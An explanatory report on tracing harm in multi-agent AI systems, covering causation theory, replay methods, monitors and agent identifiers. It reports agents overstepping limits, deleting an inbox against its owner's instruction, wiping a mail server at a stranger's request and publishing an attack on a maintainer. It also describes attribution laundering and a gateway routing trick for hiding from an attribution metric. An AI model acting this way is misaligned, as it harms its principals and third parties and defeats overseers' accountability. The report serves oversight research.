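# Tracing harm to an agent, a principal or an interaction among many AI agents

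## Three questions after a harm involving many agents

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, sending messages or changing things outside itself. Companies run agents to write code, answer customers and book travel, and private users run their own. Agents also act on one another. Two coding agents may edit the same files, or one firm's purchasing agent may bargain with another firm's sales agent. When harm follows, somebody has to work out where it came from. This work, called attribution, links an outcome to the agent, the person or organisation, or the interaction that caused it.

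Nearly every such inquiry involves a few other parties. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The operator deploys the agent and holds the account it runs through. The operator is often also the principal, but a company can hire an outside firm to run its agent. The vendor hosts the model the agent calls and logs those calls. An overseer is anyone whose job is to find out what happened, such as a regulator, platform, vendor or incident investigator.

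Detecting trouble is a separate task from tracing its cause. A detector raises an alarm when behaviour departs from what is normal or permitted. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a system that maps agents' interactions as a graph and looks for anomalies in single agents, the links between them and whole paths through the graph. An alarm on a path through five agents narrows the search, but it can leave open which agent started the trouble and on whose instructions. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes another monitoring system, with separate components for detection and root-cause analysis that were evaluated separately. It also has a filter that cut the rate of false positives, which have no underlying fault to trace, by about 60% on average. Harm can also build up without raising an alarm when every agent does what its designer expected.

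### Where a harm can come from

Sometimes the evidence points at a single agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost her email inbox to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, as Goldman (2026) reported. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier material to make room for more, and by Yue's account this dropped her instruction. The agent's actions contradicted its principal's request, so the agent is the natural place to look. Even so, Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". She had earlier deleted every "be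 proactive" line she could find in the agent's configuration files, but said she might have missed one.

The same month, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library, who had rejected its code. The open question was the principal's role. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The 75% covers two possibilities that place the fault differently. The operator may have written a combative character file for the agent, with lines such as "Don't stand down", or the agent may have rewritten that file itself over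 time. Most of the evidence on this point comes from the operator, whom nobody can verify and who has a reason to play down their own part.

The third possibility is that the harm lies in the interaction. The clearest everyday case is older than language-model agents and involved only simple pricing programs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking more than a million dollars each for an out-of-print book about flies. Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out both rules from the public listings. Once a day one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be cheapest. The other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's, probably because it did not own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. A full round therefore multiplied the price by

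0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

The price grows without limit whenever the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1. At 27% a day, a price of $135 passes $23 million in about 51 days. Neither rule is absurd, and either one would have produced a fixed price against a competitor whose price was fixed. One can still fault both sellers for not setting an upper limit, as Eisen does, but the listed price resulted from the interaction between their rules.

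Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a version with language models in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a request that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, which suit an executive at head office, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. An investigator could blame the chatbot for the omission, the booking agent for the guess, or the company for letting the two communicate in free text.

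At the far end, Reid and colleagues describe diffuse causation, where no step was decisive because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions. One of their cases seems to fit, though they discuss it separately as a failure to manage a shared resource. A team of agents shares a daily allowance of credits for an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever doing so helps its task, so the credits run out early and every task stalls, including those of the agents that used little. They argue that where causation is diffuse, one can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together.

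Researchers have not agreed on which of these targets a method should look for. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) finds no unified definition of the target of attribution in multi-agent systems, and notes that many studies reduce the problem to naming one agent, one step or one cause. A method that has to name one culprit will name one of the two booksellers, even if the harm came from their interaction.

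### What happened, what caused it and who answers for it

Even when the target is clear, three jobs remain. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for collecting evidence about groups of agents, that current practice conflates them. Reconstruction establishes what occurred, including which agent sent which message, called which tool and changed which file. Causal attribution establishes what caused the harm. Accountability settles who is answerable. In their view, each job has its own standard of evidence, and regulators and courts need an answer on accountability.

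The paper proposes a standard of evidence for each kind of claim. A story pieced together from correlations in a log can only suggest hypotheses. A sealed log, with proof that nobody altered it and that nothing is missing from the channels it covers, supports a description of what the system recorded. To claim a cause, investigators must also replay the episode with an event or an agent suppressed and see whether the harm still occurs. To name a principal, they need all of that plus corroboration from independent records under separate control. The standards are strict because a sealed log is easy to obtain and will be the main evidence in most investigations, and the paper warns that using it alone to accuse a named party leads forensic systems to confident mistakes. Nobody has yet built the system these rules are designed for, and no court has adopted them, but the three questions can be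 kept separate without it.

In a case reported in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. What happened and its immediate cause are clear, but the paper leaves open who should answer for the deletion. The candidates include the agent that carried out the request, the developers of the framework that gave it unrestricted access to the machine, and the company that trained the model to be susceptible to this kind of pressure. *Agents of Chaos* adds that when agents also trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that are hard to attribute cleanly.

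*AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system, reports its findings under the four headings of negligence law: which duties applied, which of them the principal breached, whether the breach affected the outcome, and what harm the outcome caused. Causation is only one of the four, so a principal may have caused a harm without breaching a duty, or breached a duty without affecting the outcome.

Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation assign accountability before anything goes wrong, to a system owner or to whoever approves the agent's actions, so that it need not depend on finding a single decisive actor afterwards. In *HANSARD*, by contrast, naming a principal requires the most evidence. The two approaches suit different circumstances. A company can decide which manager answers for its own booking agents but not who answers for another company's, so the demand for independent evidence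 seems much more reasonable once a second company is involved.

### Why several principals make it harder

When there are several principals, different parties hold different parts of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "attribution" more narrowly than most, to mean finding the operator who deployed a given agent. In its account, the affected party sees the harmful actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, but none of this identifies the vendor, the session or the account behind the agent. The vendor has only a log of each model call, with its input, output, time, session and account. It cannot see what the agent then did in the world, or tell which of its many simultaneous sessions an outside complaint is about.

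One of their examples is a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with requests. The company can block the traffic, but it cannot tell the operator to fix the agent because it does not know who the operator is. The operator may not know that anything is wrong. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, faced the same problem on a larger scale in a 2026 intrusion. It contained the attack but could not identify the vendor from the traffic. Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the victim's evidence to the vendor's records by planting a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it and asking the vendor to search its logs for that signal.

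They acknowledge that human attackers leave the same gap, and that investigators do close it, case by case, with platform records, financial trails and legal process. They worry about volume, since one operator can run many agents at machine speed and each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

The evidence may be split among more than two parties. Sardianos and colleagues list four that would hold evidence in a realistic incident: the model provider, the maker of the software that coordinates the agents, the provider of the tools, and the deployer. The operator of MJ Rathbun switched between models from several providers, so that no one company had a complete record. If an operator runs a model on their own machines, no outside log of the model calls exists. Even when all the parties cooperate, their interests in the result conflict. Reid and colleagues anticipate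 disputes in which each principal maintains that its own agent acted correctly.

### Three settings

How much an overseer can do about this depends on what rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance shared by any two agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It can log each action, message and handoff, give every running copy of an agent its own identity, tie each identity to a named owner, and stop any agent. Attribution can still fail because the relevant information is scattered across the working memories of many agents. If several people's agents share one service account, actions can be traced only to that account. The organisation can close these gaps in its records with existing technology, but better records cannot resolve diffuse causation, where no single step was decisive. An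 organisation can also leave singular governance without noticing, for example when a customer sends an AI browser to deal with the organisation's service agent.

In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each organisation can see and control only its own agents. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it, but the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The fault is entirely in the buyer's systems, which the seller cannot inspect. The buyer cannot undo the sale alone, so its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

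Only the body that runs the shared environment can require verifiable identities and a common log that reveals tampering, watch for patterns across all the agents, and suspend participants. It can also have each member sign the record of what its own agents did. A signature commits the member to that version of events but does not prove that the action took place. Much of this is still in the future. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly ran internal assistants or narrowly limited customer-service agents, and rarely connected agents to one another by design.

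Open environments have no common authority. An organisation can log its own side of an exchange, label its own agents, limit what they may do and refuse to deal with strangers. It cannot make the other side identify itself or keep records, and an agent that behaves badly can return under a new name. Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. "Without identity, attribution collapses," Reid and colleagues write. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. The matplotlib maintainer faced the same problem. The agent's posts and code were public on GitHub from the start, but the operator's side of the story came out only because the operator chose to tell it.

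## What theory says about one cause among many

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, work for different companies and use the same online service, which fails when it receives more than 70 requests a second. All three send 40 requests a second at the same time, 120 in all, and the service fails. Which agent caused the failure?

The question is what caused this particular failure (actual causation), not whether heavy traffic brings down services in general. The usual tool is the but-for test, which courts also use. It counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Without any one of the three agents, the other two still send 80 requests a second and the service still fails. So the test counts no agent as a cause, and each company can truthfully say that its agent made no difference.

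But stopping any two agents leaves only 40 requests a second, and the service stays up. This is called overdetermination. More causes were present than the failure needed, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. The same may be true of the team of agents that used up a shared allowance of credits.

### The original and modified definitions

The most influential repair of the but-for test comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, describe a situation with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. In the overload case, let A, B and C each equal 1 if that agent sends its requests and 0 if it does not. Whether the service fails, F, then follows the equation

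F = 1 if 40 × (A + B + C) > 70, and F = 0 otherwise.

To work out what would have happened in other circumstances, an analyst sets a variable to a chosen value, ignores whatever normally determines it, and recalculates the other variables.

On the original definition, as Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restates it, an event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

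1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning some setting of other variables, under which the harm depends on the event. With the contingency in place, changing the event removes the harm. Leaving the event as it was preserves the harm, even if variables outside the contingency go back to their actual values.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as the cause of a fire.

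A is a cause because its requests make the difference in the contingency where B sends nothing. A and C then send 80 requests a second and the service fails, whereas C alone would send only 40 and the service would keep running. By symmetry, B and C are causes too.

The freedom to choose any contingency leads to odd results in other cases. In one puzzle that Halpern discusses, someone loads an accomplice's gun, the accomplice never fires, and another person shoots the prisoner. The original definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the accomplice had fired and the real killer had not. Halpern and Pearl revised the definition in 2005 to deal with this case, but other odd results remained. If a candidate wins an election 17–2 and a third candidate gets no votes, the revised definition still counts the two people who voted for the loser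 as causes of the victory.

Halpern's modified definition allows only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. In the overload case, B and C did send their requests, so they must still send them when A is removed, and the failure still happens. A is therefore not a cause by itself, and neither is B or C. Changing any two of the agents together averts the failure, while changing only one does not, so each pair is a cause and each agent is part of a cause.

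Halpern sees merit in both answers. The original definition lets one call each agent a cause, as many people would. The modified one distinguishes a harm that needed several contributions from a harm that would have happened with fewer. But it can also exclude a contributor from the causes entirely. In his example, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and the fish die. Under the modified definition, each company is a cause if it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, and only the two together are a cause if it takes 50. If it takes 80, the larger polluter is the only cause, although Halpern notes that the smaller one would typically be considered a contributing cause in law.

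In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. He derives twelve formal definitions of his own, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's. He does not claim to have found the right definition, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right.

### Degrees, blame and shares

On all these definitions something either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale based on the original definition. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

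1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that one has to change before the harm depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every supporter's vote was critical, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, and the degree is 1/6. In the overload case one other agent must fall silent before A matters, which gives A a degree of 1/2.

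B and C also get 1/2, so the degrees add up to 1.5 and are not shares of a whole. They also shrink as the number of agents grows. With ten such agents, eight others would have to be silent before the outcome depended on A, so each agent's degree would be 1/9.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define blame as the expected degree of responsibility over all the situations the person acting considered possible beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none knows whose rifle holds the only live bullet. The one who had it has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Now suppose A's company had thought there was a 90% chance that its agent would be the only heavy user and a 10% chance that there would be one other. A does no harm alone, but with one other heavy user the harm depends on A, so the company's degree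 of blame is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If, as a lawyer might argue, the company should have known about both of the others, its degree of blame is 1/2.

For shares that do add up, researchers usually turn to the Shapley value, which Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, dates to 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To apply it to a harm, let v(S) be the probability that stopping all the agents in a set S averts the harm. In the overload case v is 0 for any single agent and 1 for any pair or for all three. The share of agent i among n agents is

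φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of agents in it. For A, only the sets {B} and {C} contribute, and each has a weight of 1/6, so A's share is 1/3. Put more simply, if one stops the agents in a random order, the failure goes away at the second stop, and each agent has a one in three chance of being second.

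Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate a theorem that the Shapley value is the only method that assigns exactly the total blame, treats agents with equal contributions equally, and makes an agent's blame depend only on its marginal contributions and never fall as these rise. But they also prove that under this method an agent can receive more blame after changing to a policy that improves the team's results, even if every other agent's behaviour stays the same.

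The alternatives have their own faults. Blaming each agent only for what it alone could have improved, which is close to the but-for test, assigns no blame in the overload case. The Banzhaf index, which weights every set equally, assigns 1/2 to each of the three agents, so the total blame exceeds the harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both the bad incentive and the excess blame but leaves some of the harm unassigned. All of this concerns a team's average performance, so it does not automatically carry over to a single incident between strangers.

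Chance complicates the calculation further. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two driverless cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Had it braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They measure a group's contribution by the chance of a crash if its members act as they did while everyone else tries to avoid one. That chance is 1 for both cars together, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0.12 for the empty group, where both cars brake. The Shapley formula then gives the first car 0.64 and the second 0.24. The first car gets the larger share because it passed up the better chance to prevent the crash. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, since they might have crashed even if both had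 braked.

### A backup and a chain

Suppose agent A sends 80 requests a second to a service and the service fails. Agent B sends nothing, but its operator has set it to send the same 80 if A does not. The service would still fail if either agent alone were stopped, so neither passes the but-for test, though most people would say that A caused the failure.

Philosophers discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then removes Suzy's throw. The bottle now survives, so her throw is a cause. Applying the same method to the two agents means holding B at its actual inaction and stopping A. The service then receives nothing and stays up, so A is a cause. Holding other facts fixed in this way does not make B's inaction a cause.

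One can object that B would never have stayed idle in a world without A. Chockler and Halpern face the same doubt about Suzy. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if one may suppose that Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses, and 1/2 if that is too far-fetched.

Definitions of causation face a deeper problem when agents react to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because if the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. By the same reasoning,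 a security agent that protects one server could count as a cause of the attack on another.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add two requirements. The cause and the contingency together must contain nothing superfluous, so the bodyguard no longer counts as a cause. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined world. They tested how often the modified definition violates these requirements in simulated rounds of Goofspiel, a card game. Correcting the violations changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with a maximum total change of 50% to 112% depending on the method. So the choice of definition can greatly affect how much responsibility each agent bears when agents respond to each other.

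In a chain, every agent is necessary for the harm. Suppose A proposes a faulty change to the service's settings, B approves it and C installs it. Any one of them could have prevented the failure, and each is a cause on every definition above, with a degree of responsibility of 1. A's proposal caused harm only through what B and C did. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives a way to split an action's total effect into the part that occurs through later agents' actions and the part that occurs through their environment, and then to divide the first part among those agents.

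### The synergy residual and attribution laundering

Sardianos and colleagues propose a number that shows how far a harm depends on the combination of agents. Their synergy residual compares what one achieves by stopping all the agents together with what one achieves by stopping each alone:

synergy residual = [ v(all) − sum of v(each) ] / v(all).

The residual is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 in the overload case. It is also 1 in the backup case, since stopping either agent alone averts no harm. In the chain it is (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. The residual can never exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. It is meaningless if stopping every agent would not have reduced the harm. Subtracting it from 1 does not give the fraction of the harm due to individuals.

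| | Overload: A, B and C all send | Backup: A sends, B waits | Chain: A, B and C in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that pass the but-for test | none | none | A, B, C |
| Causes on the modified definition | each pair | A | A, B, C |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | A 1, B 0 | 1 each |
| Shapley share | 1/3 each | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Synergy residual | 1 | 1 | −2 |

No row is enough by itself. The Shapley shares are identical for the overload and the chain, although any agent could have prevented the failure alone in the chain and none could have in the overload. In the backup case, B gets half the blame even though it did nothing. The residual distinguishes the overload from the chain but not from the backup case. Distinguishing those two requires the modified definition.

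*FunnelAudit* (2026), a study of recommender systems that draw on several sources of suggestions, provides evidence of the same weakness in Shapley-type scores. It compares the highest-scoring control in each incident with an exact test of which controls were responsible. The top scorer was a responsible control in at least 96% of incidents when the question was why something had been included, but in between 25% and 61% when the question was why something had been left out. The scores average over many imagined situations, including some in which the outcome under investigation never occurs.

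Sardianos and colleagues designed the residual to detect what they call attribution laundering, which is spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. If a company that wants to take down a rival's service sends 120 requests a second from one agent, that agent is plainly the cause. If it splits the traffic among three agents, none passes the but-for test, and adding more agents further lowers each one's degree of responsibility. The residual instead rises to 1.

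The residual is the same, however, when the three agents belong to strangers who never planned anything. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that systems with spare agents for reliability have this structure by design. The two situations differ in who the principals are. An overseer that can show all three agents belong to one company can treat them as a unit, and v for that unit is 1. The company then passes the but-for test even though none of its agents does individually.

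They also acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the residual or studied how it behaves when a system is partly redundant and partly a chain. A small change to the overload case suggests that this is a serious gap. If the requests from A, B and C all pass through a gateway agent that belongs to a fourth company, stopping the gateway averts the failure, so its v is 1 and the residual drops to (1 − 1) / 1 = 0, the same value as for a single culprit with three bystanders. Somebody who routes an act through one innocent but indispensable agent can therefore keep the redundancy from showing up in the residual, and the but-for test will then identify the innocent agent as the cause.

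### From equations to replays

Everything so far assumes that the investigator knows the equations. Halpern and Pearl accept in the longer version of their paper that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one, and they regard this as a feature. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) concedes that judgments of actual causation are to that extent subjective. In the overload case, suppose that an overload of 120 requests a second keeps the service down for longer than one of 80. Then no single agent is a but-for cause if the harm is described as "the service failed", but every agent is if it is described as "the service was down for six hours instead of two". When chance is involved, several models can also fit the same behaviour equally well and still differ on what would have happened otherwise, as Triantafyllou and colleagues point out in their work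 on actual causality.

With software, investigators can also rerun the episode with something changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this for the steps of a single agent. The method keeps every step before a chosen one fixed, has the model make that step's decision again, and runs forward many times to see how often the bad outcome returns. Redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones, so a harmless early step can appear to have caused the harm. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a measurable difference. In a test on an artificial model where two steps had to go wrong together, those steps received estimated Shapley shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received almost nothing. The shares added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. The tests used only artificial models with known answers, and the demonstrations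 replaced real tools with imitations.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several corrected versions of a step, and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. Trying more corrections can therefore raise a step's score but never lower it.

Sardianos and colleagues require a replay for any causal claim. They would suppress a whole agent, hold a chosen set of other events at their recorded values, and repeat the run many times. They would count the agent as a cause only if the lower end of a 95% interval for its effect is above a threshold stated in advance. The number of repetitions matters even when every replay gives the same result. If stopping A and B averts the failure in 20 replays out of 20, a standard 95% interval for the true probability of averting it still extends down to about 84%. If a search fails, they would report "no cause found"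 with the maximum number of events held fixed, and would never treat the result as proof of innocence.

All of this depends on the replay being faithful. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states from a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and compared each continuation with the original run. They used a fixed script in place of a language model. The continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they always agreed. The final grade was the same in every case, so the experiment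 does not show that such mismatches lead to wrong attributions, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who relies on a replay should measure and report how well it matches the original.

Language models are harder to repeat. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same input, even at settings meant to remove randomness, and so reports how often the replayed actions match. If a vendor changes a hosted model without notice, the version that acted may no longer exist. Sardianos and colleagues say investigators should then make no causal claim.

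Replay also does not entirely remove the need for a model. The replay design feeds agents the recorded responses of their tools, but in the overload case the recording shows only how the service behaved at 120 requests a second, so someone still has to establish how it behaves at 40. In the backup case, B did nothing, so a log of actions does not show its instructions to step in. A replay reveals them only if B's operator hands over the agent.

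### Computation and human judgment

Three agents form only eight possible sets, counting the empty one, so a person can check them all by hand. Thirty agents form more than a billion. Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under his modified definition, so no known method is efficient in every case. Under the original definition, the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is even harder. Computing an exact degree of responsibility is at least as hard as checking for a cause, because the degree is above zero only for causes.

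In practice, researchers approximate. Shah estimates Shapley shares from a sample of random orders. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) looks for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising branches. Sardianos and colleagues limit how many events they will hold fixed, and expect the replays to take more computation than the search. That seems right for a handful of agents and a low limit, but a low limit also makes it easier to miss a cause hidden by many backups.

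Even an exact answer may not match people's judgments. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an early experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. A version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted those judgments better than a simple but-for model did. But according to Sardianos and colleagues, a 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues compared formal measures with human judgments in tasks where several agents act in sequence, and found no measure that matched people consistently.

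Part of the explanation may be that people consider roles as well as what would have happened otherwise. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a hacking case involving a human and an AI system, whose roles the experimenters then swapped. When the AI system had medium autonomy, participants assigned more causality and blame to whichever one carried out the hacking. If every agent in a chain was necessary for the harm, the but-for test would treat the one that gave the instruction the same as the one that carried it out.

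Chockler and Halpern did not intend their measure to settle moral questions, since it leaves out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had. Similarly, the design Sardianos and colleagues propose for investigations would give a tribunal the evidence and the measures but let the tribunal decide the verdict.

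## Agent identifiers and the link to a principal

The calculations for the overload case depend on knowing which agents sent the requests and which companies those agents worked for, but the service can log only the incoming traffic. Agent identifiers would supply the missing information. An identifier is a label on an agent's actions that shows which agent acted, and it may also link the agent to a principal. Tail numbers do this for aircraft and licence plates for cars.

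### What an identifier can name

An identifier can refer to at least five different things, so two people who both say they have identified an agent may know different facts about it.

| What the identifier names | Example | What may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the name of a model family | every agent built on that model, at any company |
| Release | a version number, or a fingerprint of the model's weights | every copy of that release |
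| Running instance | one chat session, or one agent at work on one task | nothing else, if the issuer does its job |
| Account | a login or an access key | every person and agent that uses the login |
| Principal | a person or company | every agent that acts for them |

To warn everyone who uses a faulty release, an overseer needs to know which release it is. To stop one agent spamming a forum, it needs to identify the instance, because blocking the release would also stop every harmless copy. To seek compensation, it needs to identify the principal. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that instances of one system can behave differently because their users give them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

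Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give a formal version of the difference between unique and partial identifiers. Within some domain, such as a single trading platform, a unique identifier has to meet two conditions:

1. id(x) has a value for every agent x.
2. id(x) ≠ id(y) whenever x and y are different agents.

A partial identifier is an attribute for which at least two members of the domain have the same value. In the paper's example, AgentX and AgentY come from the same release, so both have the weight hash 0x9af4 (a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file). An investigator who finds that hash knows which release the agent came from, but not whether it was AgentX or AgentY. By the same definition, the owner's name is a partial identifier if one owner runs two or more agents.

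Ramil and colleagues use a decentralised identifier as the unique identifier, which an agent's owner can create from a cryptographic key without going through a central registry. The agent proves that it owns the identifier by signing a challenge with the matching private key. This proves only that the signer holds the key, so a copy of the agent that includes the key also passes. An operator can also replace the model behind the agent and keep the same key.

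Ramil and colleagues try to catch such a swap by comparing an agent's behaviour with its documentation. An agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds but takes 220 would raise a flag. They acknowledge that an overloaded server could raise the same flag, so the flag is weak evidence of a swap. Unique identifiers also don't limit how many identities one person can have. In their threat model, attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost.

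### Labels, cards and ancestors

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal to attach identifiers to selected outputs of an agent. A request to another company's service could carry one in its header, and an image could carry one as a watermark. Designers would have to decide which outputs need an identifier, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an AI agent was involved. Watermarks are less dependable than headers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that fairly simple manipulation can remove, forge or degrade them.

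The identifier could lead to what *Visibility into AI Agents* calls an agent card. The card might describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. It might also describe the particular instance, including its goals, tools and permissions, and list the people and companies involved, such as the user and the developers. A regulator that received complaints about a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the vendor to investigate the agent or shut it down.

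*IDs for AI Systems* proposes an identifier for each running instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. If a user has the model answer again and continues from both answers, each branch gets its own identifier, since the two can go on to do different things. The paper also proposes linking each instance to the instances that created it and those it created.

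Chan and colleagues illustrate these links with a user whose agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different vendors, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier with the call. When victims complain, police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and, with the vendors' help, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably identify the user by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers might only save time. The identifiers would also fail if the user chose vendors that don't issue them, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without them.

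Existing credentials cannot supply these links. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account using a digital pass, called a token, instead of the password. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OAuth token belongs to one service. It cannot connect an agent's activity at one company to its activity at another, or a sub-agent to its creator. Internet addresses can change, and several people can share one.

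The 2025 paper also distinguishes an agent's identifier from identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when someone has a legal claim, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Identity binding does not settle who is liable, because the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and their employer could each bear some responsibility.

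According to *IDs for AI Systems*, a recipient can rely on an identifier only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its stated author, belongs to the instance in question, and has an author the recipient trusts. Encryption and digital signatures can help with the first three conditions but not with trust in the author. Website privacy seals show how that trust can be misplaced. TRUSTe often certified privacy policies without performing the checks it advertised, and a 2009 study that Chan and colleagues cite found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. An honest author's information can also be out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

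### A delegation chain, step by step

A delegation chain is a sequence of grants of authority, from a principal to an agent and on to further agents. Suppose Dana authorises agent A to arrange her travel. Agent A hires agent B, a flight specialist that another company runs, and B buys a ticket through an airline's booking service. Dana, A and B each have a private key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check the signatures.

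Dana first signs a statement that the holder of A's key may spend up to $2,000 on travel until Friday and may pass on part of that authority. When the airline receives the chain, it can check that Dana's key signed exactly this text and that the grant has not expired. If Dana publishes withdrawals, the airline can also check that Dana has not withdrawn the grant. This check could have prevented the marketplace sale in which the purchasing agent missed its buyer's correction, if the buyer had published the change and the seller had looked up the grant at the moment of sale.

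The signature does not show that the key belongs to Dana. The airline needs somebody it trusts, such as her bank or employer, to vouch for that. The airline also cannot tell from the signature whether Dana signed the grant herself or a program on her computer did.

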